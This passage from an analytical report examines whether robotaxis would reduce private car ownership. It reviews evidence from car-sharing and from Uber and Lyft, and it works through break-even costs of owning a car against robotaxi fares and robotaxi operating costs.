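*The Effect of Car Sharing on Car Sales* (2017) compares monthly registrations of new cars across German cities and finds that free-floating services reduced sales in the largest ones. But new-car sales also fall when households buy used cars instead, so lower sales don't necessarily mean that people own fewer cars.

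Czarnetzki compared two large surveys of Hamburg residents, from 2016–17 and 2023–24. The share of licence holders who belonged to a car-sharing service rose from 13% to 24%, but the share of members living in a household without a car barely changed, from 46% to 44%. The share of members who practically never used the service rose from 16% to 24%.

The growth in membership may still have reduced car ownership. The share of members without a car held steady at 44–46% while membership nearly doubled, so there were many more car-free members than before. Czarnetzki's figures imply that the share of all licence holders without a car at home rose from about 29% to 32%. Car-sharing could account for part of that rise, but so could home working after the pandemic. The surveys can't separate the two because each used a different sample of people.

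Most of Hamburg's car-sharing members used only free-floating services. Of these, 41% had no car at home, compared with 64% of members who used only station-based services. Clean Energy Wire's *Free-floating car sharing has minor impact on car ownership* (2018) reported a bigger gap, with 108 private cars per 1,000 users of station-based services and 485 per 1,000 for free-floating ones. Its figures come from the German car-sharing association, which mainly represents station-based companies. In Seoul, where the services were station-based, Kim and colleagues found that car ownership among members fell over four years as car-sharing spread.

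### What carries over to robotaxis

Car-sharing excludes many people who might use a robotaxi, because its customers need a driving licence, have to walk to the car, and must be fit to drive. A robotaxi comes to the door and can carry a teenager, someone who has been drinking, or an older person who no longer drives. It might let a household give up a second car kept mainly to drive a child to school, whereas a shared car parked two streets away wouldn't help much.

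Robotaxis may also replace more private cars than car-sharing did because they suit commuting better. Martin and colleagues noted that people rarely used station-based cars to get to work, because they would pay for the car all day while it sat outside the office. A robotaxi drops the commuter off and leaves to carry someone else. Car-sharing therefore gives a household that owns a car mainly for commuting almost no reason to sell it, but robotaxis might.

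There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect from robotaxis. A customer of a station-based service can book a car for the weekend, fit child seats and drive to the coast. A robotaxi can't yet leave its service area, and a rider who books one on the spot has no guarantee of a short wait. That uncertainty also affects free-floating car-sharing, which has reduced car ownership less than station-based services have. Czarnetzki cites research that attributes this difference to free-floating cars being less reliable and harder to plan around.

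Car-sharing members were also unusually willing to live without a car. Most lived in dense cities, and most of those in the 2010 survey had no car when they joined. Robotaxis would displace many private cars only if suburban households with two cars gave some up. A large fleet alone may not bring this about. Hamburg has about three shared cars per 1,000 inhabitants, or well over 5,000 in total, more than Waymo's American fleet.

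A high car-sharing ratio also depends on members making most of their trips some other way. The average car2go member in Vancouver drove only 142 miles a year in the company's cars. Martin and Shaheen's figures imply around 75 members per car, so each car2go covered about 10,700 miles a year. By their estimates, the nine private cars it replaced would have covered between 24,000 and 51,000 miles. Members replaced most of that driving with buses, trains, cycling and walking, or stopped making the trips.

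The same limit applies to a robotaxi. At 18 rides a day, one Waymo provides 126 rides a week, enough for 63 people who each take two. If their households each cut their car ownership by 0.08 cars, as in Basel, that robotaxi would replace five private cars. But if the five households that gave up a car moved all of its trips to the robotaxi, at about three a day each, they would take 107 of the 126 rides, leaving 19 for the other 58 riders. So one robotaxi could replace five cars only if those five households also often walked, cycled or took the bus, which is much easier in Basel than in Phoenix.

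Ride-hailing is closer to a robotaxi service than car-sharing is, because it offers door-to-door rides to people who can't or don't want to drive. It has also reached far more households.

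## Did Uber and Lyft lead people to own fewer cars?

Uber and Lyft probably didn't lead people to own fewer cars in most American cities, at least up to 2017, when the most detailed data end. In a few places with good public transport, ownership may have fallen by about 1%. This weakens the case that robotaxis would replace many private cars, because Uber and Lyft already offer a similar service. But some Uber and Lyft drivers bought cars for the job, and a robotaxi fleet would not add those cars.

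### Subtracting one change from another

Comparing the number of cars in a city before and after Uber arrived shows little about Uber's effect, because Uber and Lyft spread across the United States while the country was recovering from a deep recession and people were buying cars they had put off buying. In *The New Automobility* (2018), the consultant Bruce Schaller observed that car ownership in the nine largest metropolitan areas grew faster than population between 2012 and 2016, but it might have done so without Uber.

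The economist in Alderby got round this problem by subtracting the neighbouring town's 5% rise in private cars from Alderby's 2% rise, which gave a fall of 3%. In this method, called *difference-in-differences*, economists take the change in places that gained a service and subtract the change over the same years in places that did not. The two towns need not start with the same number of cars. If the neighbour had 20,000 cars and gained 1,000, its rise would still be 5% and her answer would be the same.

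The method assumes that, without the service, car ownership in both places would have changed at the same rate. But ride-hailing companies chose where to operate and tended to start with large cities. If car ownership in those cities was already heading in a different direction, the estimate would count that difference as an effect of Uber. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before Uber arrived, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

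### A rise of 0.7%, more or less

The most detailed American study, *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2020), uses registration records from 2011 to 2017 for the country's roughly 240 million cars and light trucks, grouped into 485 urban areas. By 2017, 224 of those areas had Uber or Lyft.

Urban areas without Uber are often small towns, which are poor comparisons for cities like Boston. The team therefore estimated how likely each area was to have ride-hailing in a given year, based on its population, density, income and other characteristics. They gave more weight to areas that had no service but whose characteristics made it likely. San Francisco in 2011, the year before their records count it as served, has a weight of 6.28, while some small towns have 0.01. They also allowed each area its own steady upward or downward trend.

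After Uber or Lyft arrived, vehicle registrations per person were 0.7% higher on average than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.3%. In an area with a million cars, that is 7,000 more cars.

The evidence that the number rose at all is fairly weak. In a table in the supplement, the estimate is 1.75 times its standard error. If there were no effect, a two-sided test would produce a result at least that far from zero about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A 95% interval calculated from that table would run from about -0.1% to 1.5%. Ward and colleagues also traced registrations year by year around the date of entry. They found nothing unusual beforehand and a rise afterwards, but they advised caution because the rise was smooth and larger than their main estimate. A clearer break at the date of entry would have been stronger evidence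 that Uber caused the rise.

Results also varied widely around the average. Registrations per person fell significantly in 38 areas and rose significantly in 58, and in the other 128 the change was too small or too uncertain to call. If Uber had no effect anywhere, chance alone should have produced about 11 significant results, not 96. Either cities responded differently, or some of these results reflect ordinary local ups and downs rather than effects of Uber. Some individual estimates, which range from an 11% fall in Redding, California, to a 15.7% rise in Gainesville, Florida, suggest the second explanation. Uber reached Redding in 2016 and the data stop in 2017, and it seems unlikely that a new taxi app removed one car in nine from a small city in under two years. The team did not rely on single-city results either, since Uber arrived in each city only once.

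They looked for patterns across cities instead, and found that entry raised registrations by 0.9 percentage points more in areas that already had many cars per person, and by 0.9 points less in areas where the population was growing quickly. They suggest that people who move to a growing city can put off buying a car if Uber is there, whereas in a slow-growing city the new drivers' cars outnumber the new residents. That is plausible, but an earlier version of the work, Ward, Michalek and colleagues' *Effects of On-Demand Ridesourcing on Vehicle Ownership, Travel, Energy, and Environmental Outcomes*, found nearly the opposite. There, the increases were in large dense cities and in small family-oriented ones with few cars per person. The type of city where ride-hailing adds cars seems to depend a good deal on the model.

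### How the same cars can show a fall

*Effects of on-demand ridesourcing on vehicle ownership, fuel consumption, vehicle miles traveled* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2019) compared whole states from 2005 to 2015 and found that the arrival of Uber or Lyft cut registrations per person by 3%. When the team later added up its urban data by state, the 0.7% rise in that data also became a fall, so different records do not explain the disagreement.

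An invented example shows how this can happen. The state of Eastland has eight towns with 100,000 cars each, and ride-hailing raises ownership by 2% in every one. The states of Northland and Westland each have one city with a million cars, and ride-hailing lowers ownership by 4% in both. Averaging the ten urban areas gives a rise of 0.8%, because ownership rose in eight of them, while averaging the three states gives a fall of 2%, because ownership fell in two of them. Both averages are correct, but neither gives the change in the total number of cars, which is what a carmaker would want to know. The eight towns gained 16,000 cars and the two cities lost 80,000, so the three states together have 64,000 fewer.

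The example follows the team's explanation that Uber's effect differs between cities. Grouping by state also makes Uber's arrival date less precise, because the state model counts a whole state as served from the year Uber reached any part of it, which could be years before most residents could order a ride.

A 3% fall is also hard to reconcile with how little people used these services. Ward and colleagues report that ride-hailing accounted for about 0.5% of the country's passenger trips. If it removed 3% of the cars, people must have given up cars they hardly drove, or replaced most of their driving with something other than ride-hailing, as car-sharing members often do. The estimate is also not statistically robust. In the working paper, Ward and colleagues report that the fall was smaller and no longer significant when they dropped the weights or let each state follow its own trend. They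 also report that its significance depended on whether they included Ohio.

### Cities where many people take the bus

In *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility*, Diao, Kong and Zhao (2021) instead counted cars using the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks households how many vehicles they have. They studied 174 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2016, all of which had Uber or Lyft by 2016, and estimated the companies' effect on car ownership in several ways.

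| Comparison | Change in cars per household | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 174 areas, before and after entry | -0.03% | No |
| The ten areas with the most public transport trips per person, relative to the rest | -1.0% | Yes |
| Areas more than four years after entry | -1.1% | Yes |
| 2005 against 2016, including areas that never had the service | -0.3% | No |
| Entry predicted from distance to Uber's offices | -2.5% | Yes |

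The two falls of about 1% may well be the same fall. Only the first areas Uber entered, such as San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Chicago and Washington, had had ride-hailing for more than four years by 2016. All five are also among the ten areas with the most public transport use, so the data can't show whether ownership fell there because people had had years to adjust or because they had public transport. If time was the reason, ownership might have fallen later in other cities.

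The 2.5% fall is probably the least reliable number in the table. Uber may have entered cities where car ownership was about to change anyway, so Diao and colleagues looked for something that affected when Uber entered but was otherwise unrelated to car ownership. They chose the distance to the nearest city where Uber had its headquarters or a regional office, reasoning that nearby markets were easier to manage. But that distance may be related to car ownership in other ways. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that Uber may have put its offices near promising markets. Places close to San Francisco or New York also differ from remote ones in rents, jobs and residents' ages, all of which affect how many cars people own.

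The near-zero average also has a weakness, because every area in the main sample eventually had ride-hailing and the model therefore partly compares areas that Uber entered late with cities it had entered years before. If Uber was still reducing ownership in San Francisco when it reached a smaller city, this comparison would understate the fall in the smaller city. Including areas without ride-hailing avoids this, and the estimate is then a fall of 0.3%, still too small to distinguish from zero. The problem affects Ward and colleagues' estimate less, because most of the weight in their average falls on comparisons with areas that never had ride-hailing.

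Findings from Great Britain, which Martin, Shaheen and Wolfe (2024) describe in a review of earlier research, look rather similar. Ride-hailing had no significant effect on registrations in the country as a whole but was associated with falls of 2.2% in London and 1.1% in rural areas. The rural fall is harder to explain, since few people there could have used the service much.

Many Uber and Lyft riders would not otherwise have driven their own cars. Diao and colleagues found that public transport use fell by 8.9% on average after ride-hailing arrived, and they cite surveys in which about half of the trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, or not made at all. Ward's team found no clear average change in public transport use, so the size of the shift is disputed. But rides that replace bus trips do not replace driving, so even a large number of them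 gives people little reason to own fewer cars. In San Francisco, Ubers and Lyfts made 15% of vehicle trips within the city by 2016, yet the best evidence suggests that car ownership in similar cities fell by only about 1%, if at all.

### What happened when Uber and Lyft left Austin

Researchers can usually only ask people what they would do without a service, but in Austin, Texas, they could observe what people did when Uber and Lyft left. On May 7, 2016, voters rejected a proposal that would have let ride-hailing companies keep using their own background checks on drivers, and both companies stopped operating in the city. They returned a year later, after the state overrode the local rules.

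Hampshire, Simek and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas*, surveyed 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users online, about six months after the companies left Austin. They asked how people now made the kind of trip they had last taken with Uber or Lyft. About 42% had switched to another app, 41% used their own car and 3% took public transport. Around 9% said they had bought an additional car because of the suspension. People who said the suspension had inconvenienced them had more than five times the odds of buying one.

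The Austin result is surprisingly close to what people elsewhere said they would do. Martin, Shaheen and Wolfe surveyed 8,630 passengers in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington, D.C. in the summer of 2016. They counted an avoided purchase only if a passenger took at least 20 rides a year and said they would probably or definitely get a car if Uber and Lyft disappeared. They found 9.2 avoided purchases per 100 passengers in Los Angeles, 7.8 in San Francisco and 6.4 in Washington. When the services did disappear in Austin, about nine in 100 people bought a car. The last section gave good reasons to distrust avoided purchases, but this match is some evidence that people are not simply making them up.

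The Austin survey has no comparison group, so it can't prove that the suspension of Uber and Lyft led people to buy cars. Many American households buy a car in any half-year, and some of the Austin buyers would have done so anyway and then blamed the suspension. Annoyed customers may also have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, more people might have bought cars if a dozen smaller apps hadn't moved into Austin after the vote. In the University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017), Hampshire said that the study does not generalise to all of Austin or to other cities. According to the same account, households earning under $100,000 were more likely to buy a car, perhaps because richer ones already had one to use, and people made the trips in question 2.01 times a month, down from 5.65.

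Although 9% of users bought a car after Uber left, the number of cars did not necessarily rise by 9%. The figure excludes users who neither sold a car when Uber arrived nor bought one when it left, as well as the many residents who never used Uber.

### From riders' answers to a city's cars

People in Martin, Shaheen and Wolfe's survey had 10.9 fewer cars per 100 passengers in Los Angeles, 10.4 in San Francisco and 7.4 in Washington than they would have had without the apps. At least three quarters of that reduction came from people not buying cars. Sales made up most of the rest, about 1 to 3.5 cars per 100 passengers. An older survey by Regina Clewlow and Gouri Shankar Mishra found that 9% of ride-hailing users had got rid of at least one household car. It covered seven large metropolitan areas in 2015 and 2016, according to Transfers Magazine's *Disruptive Transportation*. Martin, Shaheen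 and Wolfe counted a sale only if the person would still have had the car without Uber and Lyft, which may be why their figure for sales is so much lower.

A reduction of 11 cars per 100 passengers can be consistent with a 1% fall in ownership, because only some residents are passengers. Suppose that one resident in ten was a regular passenger, which is a guess, and that there were 75 cars for every 100 residents, the national average. Then 7.4 to 10.9 fewer cars per 100 passengers would be about 0.7 to 1.1 fewer per 100 residents, or 1% to 1.5% of all cars. Diao and colleagues found a fall of about 1% in the ten metropolitan areas with the most public transport use, which include Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington.

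The agreement depends on the guess about passengers and could be a coincidence. Regular users were also younger, better educated and less likely to own a car than their neighbours, so self-selection may have exaggerated the survey's result. But the surveys and the census figures don't contradict each other in these three places. In the typical American city, where people take few buses and trains, the census figures show no effect on car ownership.

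### Whose cars were the extra ones?

All of these estimates combine the effects on riders and drivers. Riders may give up cars, or not buy them, because they can order a ride, while drivers may buy cars so that they can sell rides. Robotaxis have no drivers, so only the effect on riders matters for them, and car ownership could have fallen among riders even where it rose in total.

There is some evidence that drivers bought cars. Jing Gong and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study Uber's arrival in Chinese cities, and according to Ward and colleagues, they found that registrations of new cars rose by 8%. The title of their paper, *Uber Might Buy Me a Mercedes Benz*, suggests that they had drivers in mind. But an 8% rise in new cars increases the number of cars on the road by much less. If a city's dealers sell one new car a year for every ten already there, the rise adds 0.8%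 to the city's cars in a year, and less if some buyers scrap an old car or sell it outside the city. Uber and Lyft also required newer cars in some cities, which would lead some drivers to replace a car they already had.

A rough calculation for Austin suggests that drivers could explain the whole 0.7% rise in car ownership in American cities only if more than three quarters of them added a car that their city would not otherwise have had. Reason's *After Winning Regulatory Battle Against Ride-Sharing Firms, Austin Turns to Black Market* reported that about 10,000 drivers lost their work when the companies left. Austin's urban area had about 1.5 million people then, who would have had about 1.1 million cars at the national average. A 0.7% rise would be about 7,700 cars.

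That seems too many. Uber and Lyft grew by inviting people to earn money with cars they already owned, and many drivers worked only a few hours a week. If one driver in five added a car, drivers would explain about a quarter of the rise. The share could be larger, because drivers come and go, and a car bought by someone who quit after three months stays registered. If 20,000 people had driven in Austin at some point, the whole rise could be explained if two in five had added a car.

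The same numbers limit how many cars riders could have given up without the total showing it. Even if all 10,000 drivers added a car and the total rose by only 7,700, riders would have given up 2,300, or 0.2% of the city's cars. If the true rise was only 0.1%, the bottom of Ward's interval, riders gave up about 8,900, or 0.8%. With 20,000 drivers who each added a car, and a rise of 0.7%, riders would have given up 12,300, or 1.1%. Excluding drivers' cars can therefore turn a small rise into a small fall, but not a large one unless Uber and Lyft had far more drivers than anybody reported. These calculations use the average across 224 areas, and Austin's own result may have differed.

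A small percentage can still mean a respectable replacement ratio, because the service was small too. Most of the 10,000 drivers worked part-time, so 2,500 robotaxis running all day might have carried the same passengers, though that number is a guess. If riders gave up 2,300 private cars, each robotaxi would have replaced about 0.9 cars, and if they gave up 8,900, about 3.6. Both ratios are well below ten, and both depend on the generous assumption that every driver bought an extra car.

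None of these studies separates drivers' cars from riders' cars. Ward and colleagues say they measured a net result and could not identify what produced it. The census survey that Diao and colleagues used counts a driver's car like any other household's. Martin, Shaheen and Wolfe came closest because they also surveyed 5,034 drivers, but they used those answers mainly to estimate how far drivers went with the app switched off. In their passenger survey, fewer than one person in 100 had acquired a car because of Uber or Lyft, and 18 respondents said they had worked as drivers. These figures are weak evidence about drivers as a whole, since a passenger survey would include few people who drive for a living and rarely ride.

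Researchers could get the missing figure by matching Uber's and Lyft's records of which cars their drivers use, and when each one joined, against registration records. New York would be a good place to start because the city licenses each for-hire car individually, so researchers could subtract those cars from the total without the companies' help.

Robotaxis might also lead some people to buy cars, just as some Uber drivers bought cars to work. In Li and Zardini's model, some households buy a self-driving car because they can rent it out. A company that owns its whole fleet, like Waymo, gives households no such reason to buy.

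Uber and Lyft rides also cost more than rides in a cheap robotaxi would. Both companies discounted heavily in the years these studies cover, but somebody still had to pay for the driver's time, and taking an Uber for every trip would have cost most households far more than owning a car. The studies show what people did when rides became easy to order, but not what they would do if rides also became cheaper than driving.

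## Can a robotaxi cost less than owning a car?

At current fares, a robotaxi costs less than a new car only for someone who would drive it less than about 2,000 miles a year. For a typical American driver to save money by giving up a new car, fares would have to fall by more than three quarters, to about a dollar a mile. Operators' costs are probably still well above that.

### The mileage at which the two cost the same

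A car owner pays fixed costs, such as insurance, registration, loan interest and most of the car's loss of value, however little they drive. Driving adds per-mile costs for energy and wear. Someone without a car pays only fares.

Suppose a car has fixed costs of F dollars a year and costs v dollars a mile to drive, while a robotaxi costs p dollars a mile. Replacing the car with robotaxis saves F dollars a year but adds p − v dollars for each mile traveled. The switch therefore saves money overall only for people who travel fewer than F/(p − v) miles a year.

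Suppose a car's fixed costs, F, are $6,000 a year and its running costs, v, are $0.25 a mile. The break-even distance is then about 3,400 miles a year at a robotaxi fare of $2.00 a mile, 8,000 at $1.00 and about 13,300 at $0.70. If fares fell to $0.25, robotaxis would be cheaper at any distance.

Cutting the fare from $1.00 to $0.70 a mile raises the break-even distance by more than cutting it from $2.00 to $1.00. A typical private car covers about 11,000 miles a year, so small differences in fares around a dollar a mile would determine whether most owners could save money. A cut from $4 to $3 would matter to very few.

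### What a car costs in 2026

The motoring club AAA estimates each year what Americans pay to own and run a new car. Its average for 2026 is $12,863, up from $11,577 in 2025, according to Goma (2026), in *Here's How Much AAA Says It Costs To Own A Car*. AAA assumes that the owner keeps the car for five years and drives it 15,000 miles a year. Bradley and Myhre-Nunes, in *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*, give the parts:

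| Cost | Average new car, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Depreciation | $4,422 a year |
| Insurance | $2,098 a year |
| Loan interest | $1,184 a year |
| Licence, registration and taxes | $802 a year |
| **Fixed costs** | **$8,506 a year** |
| Fuel or electricity | 17.3 cents a mile |
| Maintenance, repairs and tyres | 11.7 cents a mile |
| **Per-mile cost** | **29 cents a mile** |

Depreciation is mostly a fixed cost, because a car loses value as it ages even if nobody drives it. In AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025), driving 20,000 miles a year instead of 15,000 added only $442 to depreciation, or about nine cents for each extra mile. Counting those nine cents as a per-mile cost lowers the break-even distance at a dollar a mile from about 12,000 miles to 11,500.

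The 11% rise since 2025 is partly due to a change in method. AAA added electric and hybrid models to categories that used to contain only petrol cars, and an electric medium sedan costs $3,080 a year more to own than a petrol one, mainly because it loses value about twice as fast, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AAA*. A separate index that Bradley and Myhre-Nunes describe rose only 6% in the year to October 2026, largely because of higher petrol prices.

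The choice of car matters more than the choice of year. At the annual mileage AAA assumes, a half-ton pickup costs $1.10 a mile in total and a small sedan 62 cents. A petrol medium sedan has fixed costs of about $6,540 a year and costs 27 cents a mile to run, close to the invented figures above.

Many households would not buy a new car. The average vehicle on American roads is more than twelve years old, according to Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis*. An old car has little value left to lose and often no loan, but it needs more repairs. The table below therefore includes a hypothetical older car with fixed costs of $3,000 a year plus 35 cents a mile.

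### What a robotaxi ride costs

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. The averages below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) and the medians from Obi (2026).

| Service | Average fare | Median fare |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 |
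| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Tesla, with a safety monitor aboard | $8.17 | $7.39 |

Waymo was therefore about 13% more expensive than Uber and 27% more expensive than Lyft. The difference would be smaller for passengers who normally tip. The gap had narrowed since June 2025, when an average Waymo ride cost almost $5 more than Uber and almost $6 more than Lyft, according to SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You*. Waymo had cut its prices, while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs.

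Dividing Waymo's average fare by the 4.25 miles of its average California ride gives about $4.60 a mile. That is probably too low, because Obi's rides seem to have been shorter. Tesla charged an average of $1.99 a kilometre, or $3.20 a mile, so an $8.17 ride would cover about two and a half miles. Over that distance, Waymo's average fare comes to $7.70 a mile. The comparison below uses $4.60 because it is more favorable to robotaxis.

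Tesla's fares were not a good guide to what driverless rides cost. Tesla still paid a person to sit in each car and, according to Axios, was probably subsidising rides to attract customers. Obi reported that by April 2026 Tesla's fares had risen 41% since December, though they were still roughly half of Waymo's.

| Fare per mile | Petrol medium sedan | Average new car | Older car (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
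| $4.60 (Waymo, at the low estimate) | 1,500 miles | 2,000 miles | 700 miles |
| $3.20 (Tesla, December 2025) | 2,200 | 2,900 | 1,100 |
| $2.00 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| $1.00 | 9,000 | 12,000 | 4,600 |
| $0.70 | 15,200 | 20,700 | 8,600 |

Each figure is the yearly mileage below which giving up the car saves money. Someone who switched 11,000 miles a year to Waymo would pay about $50,000, compared with less than $12,000 a year to own the average new car.

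Rearranging the formula gives a break-even fare of v + F/m for an owner who drives m miles a year. For the average new car driven 11,000 miles, that is $1.06 a mile. For a second car driven half as far, it is $1.84, which is another reason to expect owners to give up second cars first. For an old car driven 11,000 miles, the fare has to fall to 62 cents.

The table, which uses AAA's cost categories, leaves out parking, and including it would favour robotaxis. An owner who rents a city garage for $300 a month has $3,600 more in fixed costs a year. At a robotaxi fare of $4.60 a mile, that raises the break-even distance for the average new car from 2,000 miles to 2,800.

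The formula also assumes that every mile driven becomes a mile in a robotaxi, but car-sharing members did not replace their driving mile for mile. Suppose someone gives up a new car that they drove 6,000 miles a year, takes Waymos for 1,500 of those miles and spends $1,000 on buses and trains for the rest. They would pay about $7,900 a year instead of $10,200. Waymo encourages riders to combine its service with public transport, and its *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) describes credits for Bay Area riders who connect the two. Today's fares can therefore already suit a household without a car, but only where it can make most of its trips some other way.

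### Why owners seldom face the full comparison

Few people with a working car compare the $12,863 annual cost of owning one with a year of fares, because they pay the fixed costs whether or not they take robotaxis. Driving the average new car 4.25 miles costs about $1.23, and the same trip in a Waymo costs nearly $20. For a return journey of that length, a robotaxi saves the owner money only if parking would cost more than about $37. Parking can cost that much at an airport or a stadium, but not at a supermarket.

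Even at a dollar a mile, less than any operator now charges in the United States, a ride would cost more than three times as much as the energy and wear of driving a privately owned car.

When a car needs replacing, its owner can choose again whether to take on the fixed costs of owning one. Suppose a household drives the hypothetical older car 8,000 miles a year in a city where robotaxis charge a dollar a mile. The car costs $5,800 a year and robotaxis would cost $8,000, so the household keeps the car. If the gearbox fails and the car needs replacing, the average new car would cost about $10,800 a year. Robotaxis would then be about $2,800 cheaper, even though neither the fare nor the household's travel has changed.

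That household could also buy another used car. With fixed costs of $4,500 and the same running costs, the replacement would cost $7,300 a year, again less than the robotaxi. Robotaxis therefore have a harder time competing with used cars than with new ones, especially if other households start selling cars and push prices down. Smith and Wansley make the related point that, for people with low incomes, an old car may be cheaper than the same travel by robotaxi if they can find the money to buy it. Those who can't may pay more per trip, just as some bus passengers buy single tickets because they can't afford a monthly pass.

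Waiting for cars to wear out also slows any change. If households keep each car for eight years, only about one car in eight is due for replacement each year. Even if fares fell suddenly, it would therefore be years before most owners had to decide whether to replace a car.

### What it costs to run a robotaxi

A robotaxi company pays for every mile its cars drive but earns money only on miles with a passenger, so its cost per paid mile is the cost per mile driven divided by the share of miles that carry passengers. If a car costs $0.40 a mile to run and drives 45% of its miles empty, each paid mile costs $0.40 ÷ 0.55, or $0.73. If it drove 47.9% of its miles empty, Waymo's latest share in California, each paid mile would cost $0.77.

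Nobody outside the companies knows the cost per mile driven, but public figures give some idea of the parts.

Robotaxis are expensive. According to Smith and Wansley, one of Waymo's chief executives said in 2024 that the equipment on its robotaxis could cost as much as $100,000. Waymo's target is now less than $50,000 per vehicle, according to Sacra's investor research, *Booking.com of robotaxi*. Baidu already builds a robotaxi in China for $28,000 to $30,000, including the driving system.

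Staff may add more to the cost of a robotaxi ride than the car does. In late 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, then owned by General Motors, employed about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and its cars needed remote help every four to five miles. Workers have to charge and clean the cars, answer passengers and police officers, and fetch cars that get stuck. Waymo has asked DoorDash delivery drivers to close doors passengers left open.

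Remote help has probably become much cheaper since then. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about one every 200 miles. Cruise and Waymo may not have counted the same events, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, remote help would add little more than a cent to the cost of each mile. Stops per mile stayed flat as empty driving rose, so Waymo pays for remote help on empty miles too.

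The table below combines these parts for a car that drives 60,000 miles a year and lasts 300,000 miles. Electricity and maintenance follow AAA's 2026 figures for an electric medium SUV. The other inputs are guesses: each worker costs $60,000 a year, insurance costs $5,000 a car, and depots cost $6,000 a car in the high-cost case and $3,000 in the low-cost case.

| Cost per mile driven | Dear case | Cheap case |
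|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors ($100,000 or $50,000) | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| Staff, including remote help, cleaning and charging (one worker per two cars, or per ten) | 50 | 10 |
| Maintenance and tyres | 12 | 12 |
| Insurance | 8 | 8 |
| Electricity | 6 | 6 |
| Depots | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **$1.19** | **$0.58** |
| Per paid mile, 47.9% of miles empty | $2.28 | $1.11 |
| Per paid mile, 20% of miles empty | $1.49 | $0.73 |

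Unless the operator also cuts empty driving, even the low-cost case comes to slightly more than $1.06 a mile, the price at which the typical driver of a new car breaks even. If only a fifth of miles were empty, the operator could charge $1 a mile and make a profit. But at Cruise's staffing level, wages alone would come to $1.50 for every mile driven.

The table leaves out interest, profit and the cost of developing the software. If software development costs $2 billion a year and each car carries passengers for 33,000 miles a year, development would add about $3 to every paid mile with the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans for the end of 2027, and 30 cents with 200,000 cars. A company can charge less than its full cost for years while it grows, if its investors are willing, so early fares may be a poor guide to that cost.

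A company entering a new city also has to pay to map the streets and to store, charge and repair its cars, however few people ride. Smith and Wansley expect operators to want depots near the centre of demand, where land is expensive, because every trip to a distant depot adds empty miles. An Uber driver who lives in a cheap suburb pays for the commute personally.

### What the cost studies assumed

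Researchers have reached opposite answers about whether robotaxis can undercut private cars, and the difference lies mostly in their inputs.

Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Based Analysis of Autonomous Mobility Services*, estimated that a city taxi with a driver in Switzerland cost about 2.73 francs per passenger-kilometre, and that automation would cut this to about 0.41. An ordinary private car cost 0.48, including fixed costs, and a self-driving private car 0.50. With the franc and the dollar close to parity, the robotaxi cost about 66 cents per passenger-mile and the ordinary car 77. They assumed that automation would add only modestly to a car's price. Even so, they expected many people to keep owning cars, because each extra trip in a car they already own costs so little. They also warned that cleaning costs could offset much of what a fleet saved by sharing.

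Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous Taxis & Public Health*, found that a robotaxi would cost considerably more per mile than an older car. They based their estimate on San Francisco's taxi trade and included the cost of licences, cleaning and staff to monitor the cars. They compared the robotaxi with an older car rather than a new one because drivers of older, less safe cars had the most to gain from switching.

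The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Nunes and Hernandez so far. Waymo's cars have cost far more than an ordinary car, and nearly half of their California miles are empty. Smith and Wansley also cite a 2024 model by Leah Kaplan and colleagues, who counted the frontline jobs at existing robotaxi services and found much higher labour costs than earlier researchers had estimated. Other changes favour robotaxis. Baidu's robotaxi suggests that the cars need not stay expensive, remote help seems to be less frequent, and new cars have become more expensive to own.

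Estimates from consultants and investment researchers fall between those of the two studies. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts the cost at about $1.40 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla. If the Waymo figure includes empty miles, each paid mile would cost about $2.70 at California's rate of empty driving. An undated summary of Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* forecasts that robotaxis will become cheaper than taxis and ride-hailing but will still cost more than most estimates for owning a car.

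Subtracting the driver's pay from an Uber fare gives a rough check on these estimates. In New York, drivers get 75% to 80% of the base fare, according to data that Smith and Wansley cite, but they pay for the car out of that share. Obi puts the average Uber fare in San Francisco at $17.47. If the driver gets the same share of that fare, the ride is 4.25 miles long, a third of the driver's miles are empty, and the car costs 62 cents a mile (AAA's figure for a small sedan), about $9.60 is left as pay for the driver's time. Without that pay, the ride would cost about $7.90, or $1.85 a mile, and a robotaxi company would still have to pay its own staff. The driver's pay therefore explains only part of the gap between the cost of ride-hailing and the cost of ownership. To close the gap, the company's share of the fare and the empty miles would have to shrink as well.

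An owner who drives the average new car 11,000 miles a year pays about 77 cents a mile in fixed costs and 29 cents in per-mile costs. A robotaxi can spread insurance and registration over five times the distance, and most of its depreciation comes from miles driven rather than age. Whether that saving exceeds the cost of empty miles and staff depends on how busy the fleet is, so it can't be settled in advance. CleanTechnica's *One Big Reason Robotaxis Won’t Replace Owning Cars* argues that once households can buy self-driving cars, a robotaxi will always cost more per passenger mile than a private car with the same software, because empty miles add wear. This overlooks the savings on fixed costs, but it is probably right for someone who drives 20,000 miles a year and already spreads those costs thinly.

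### Would cheaper robotaxis mean cheaper rides?

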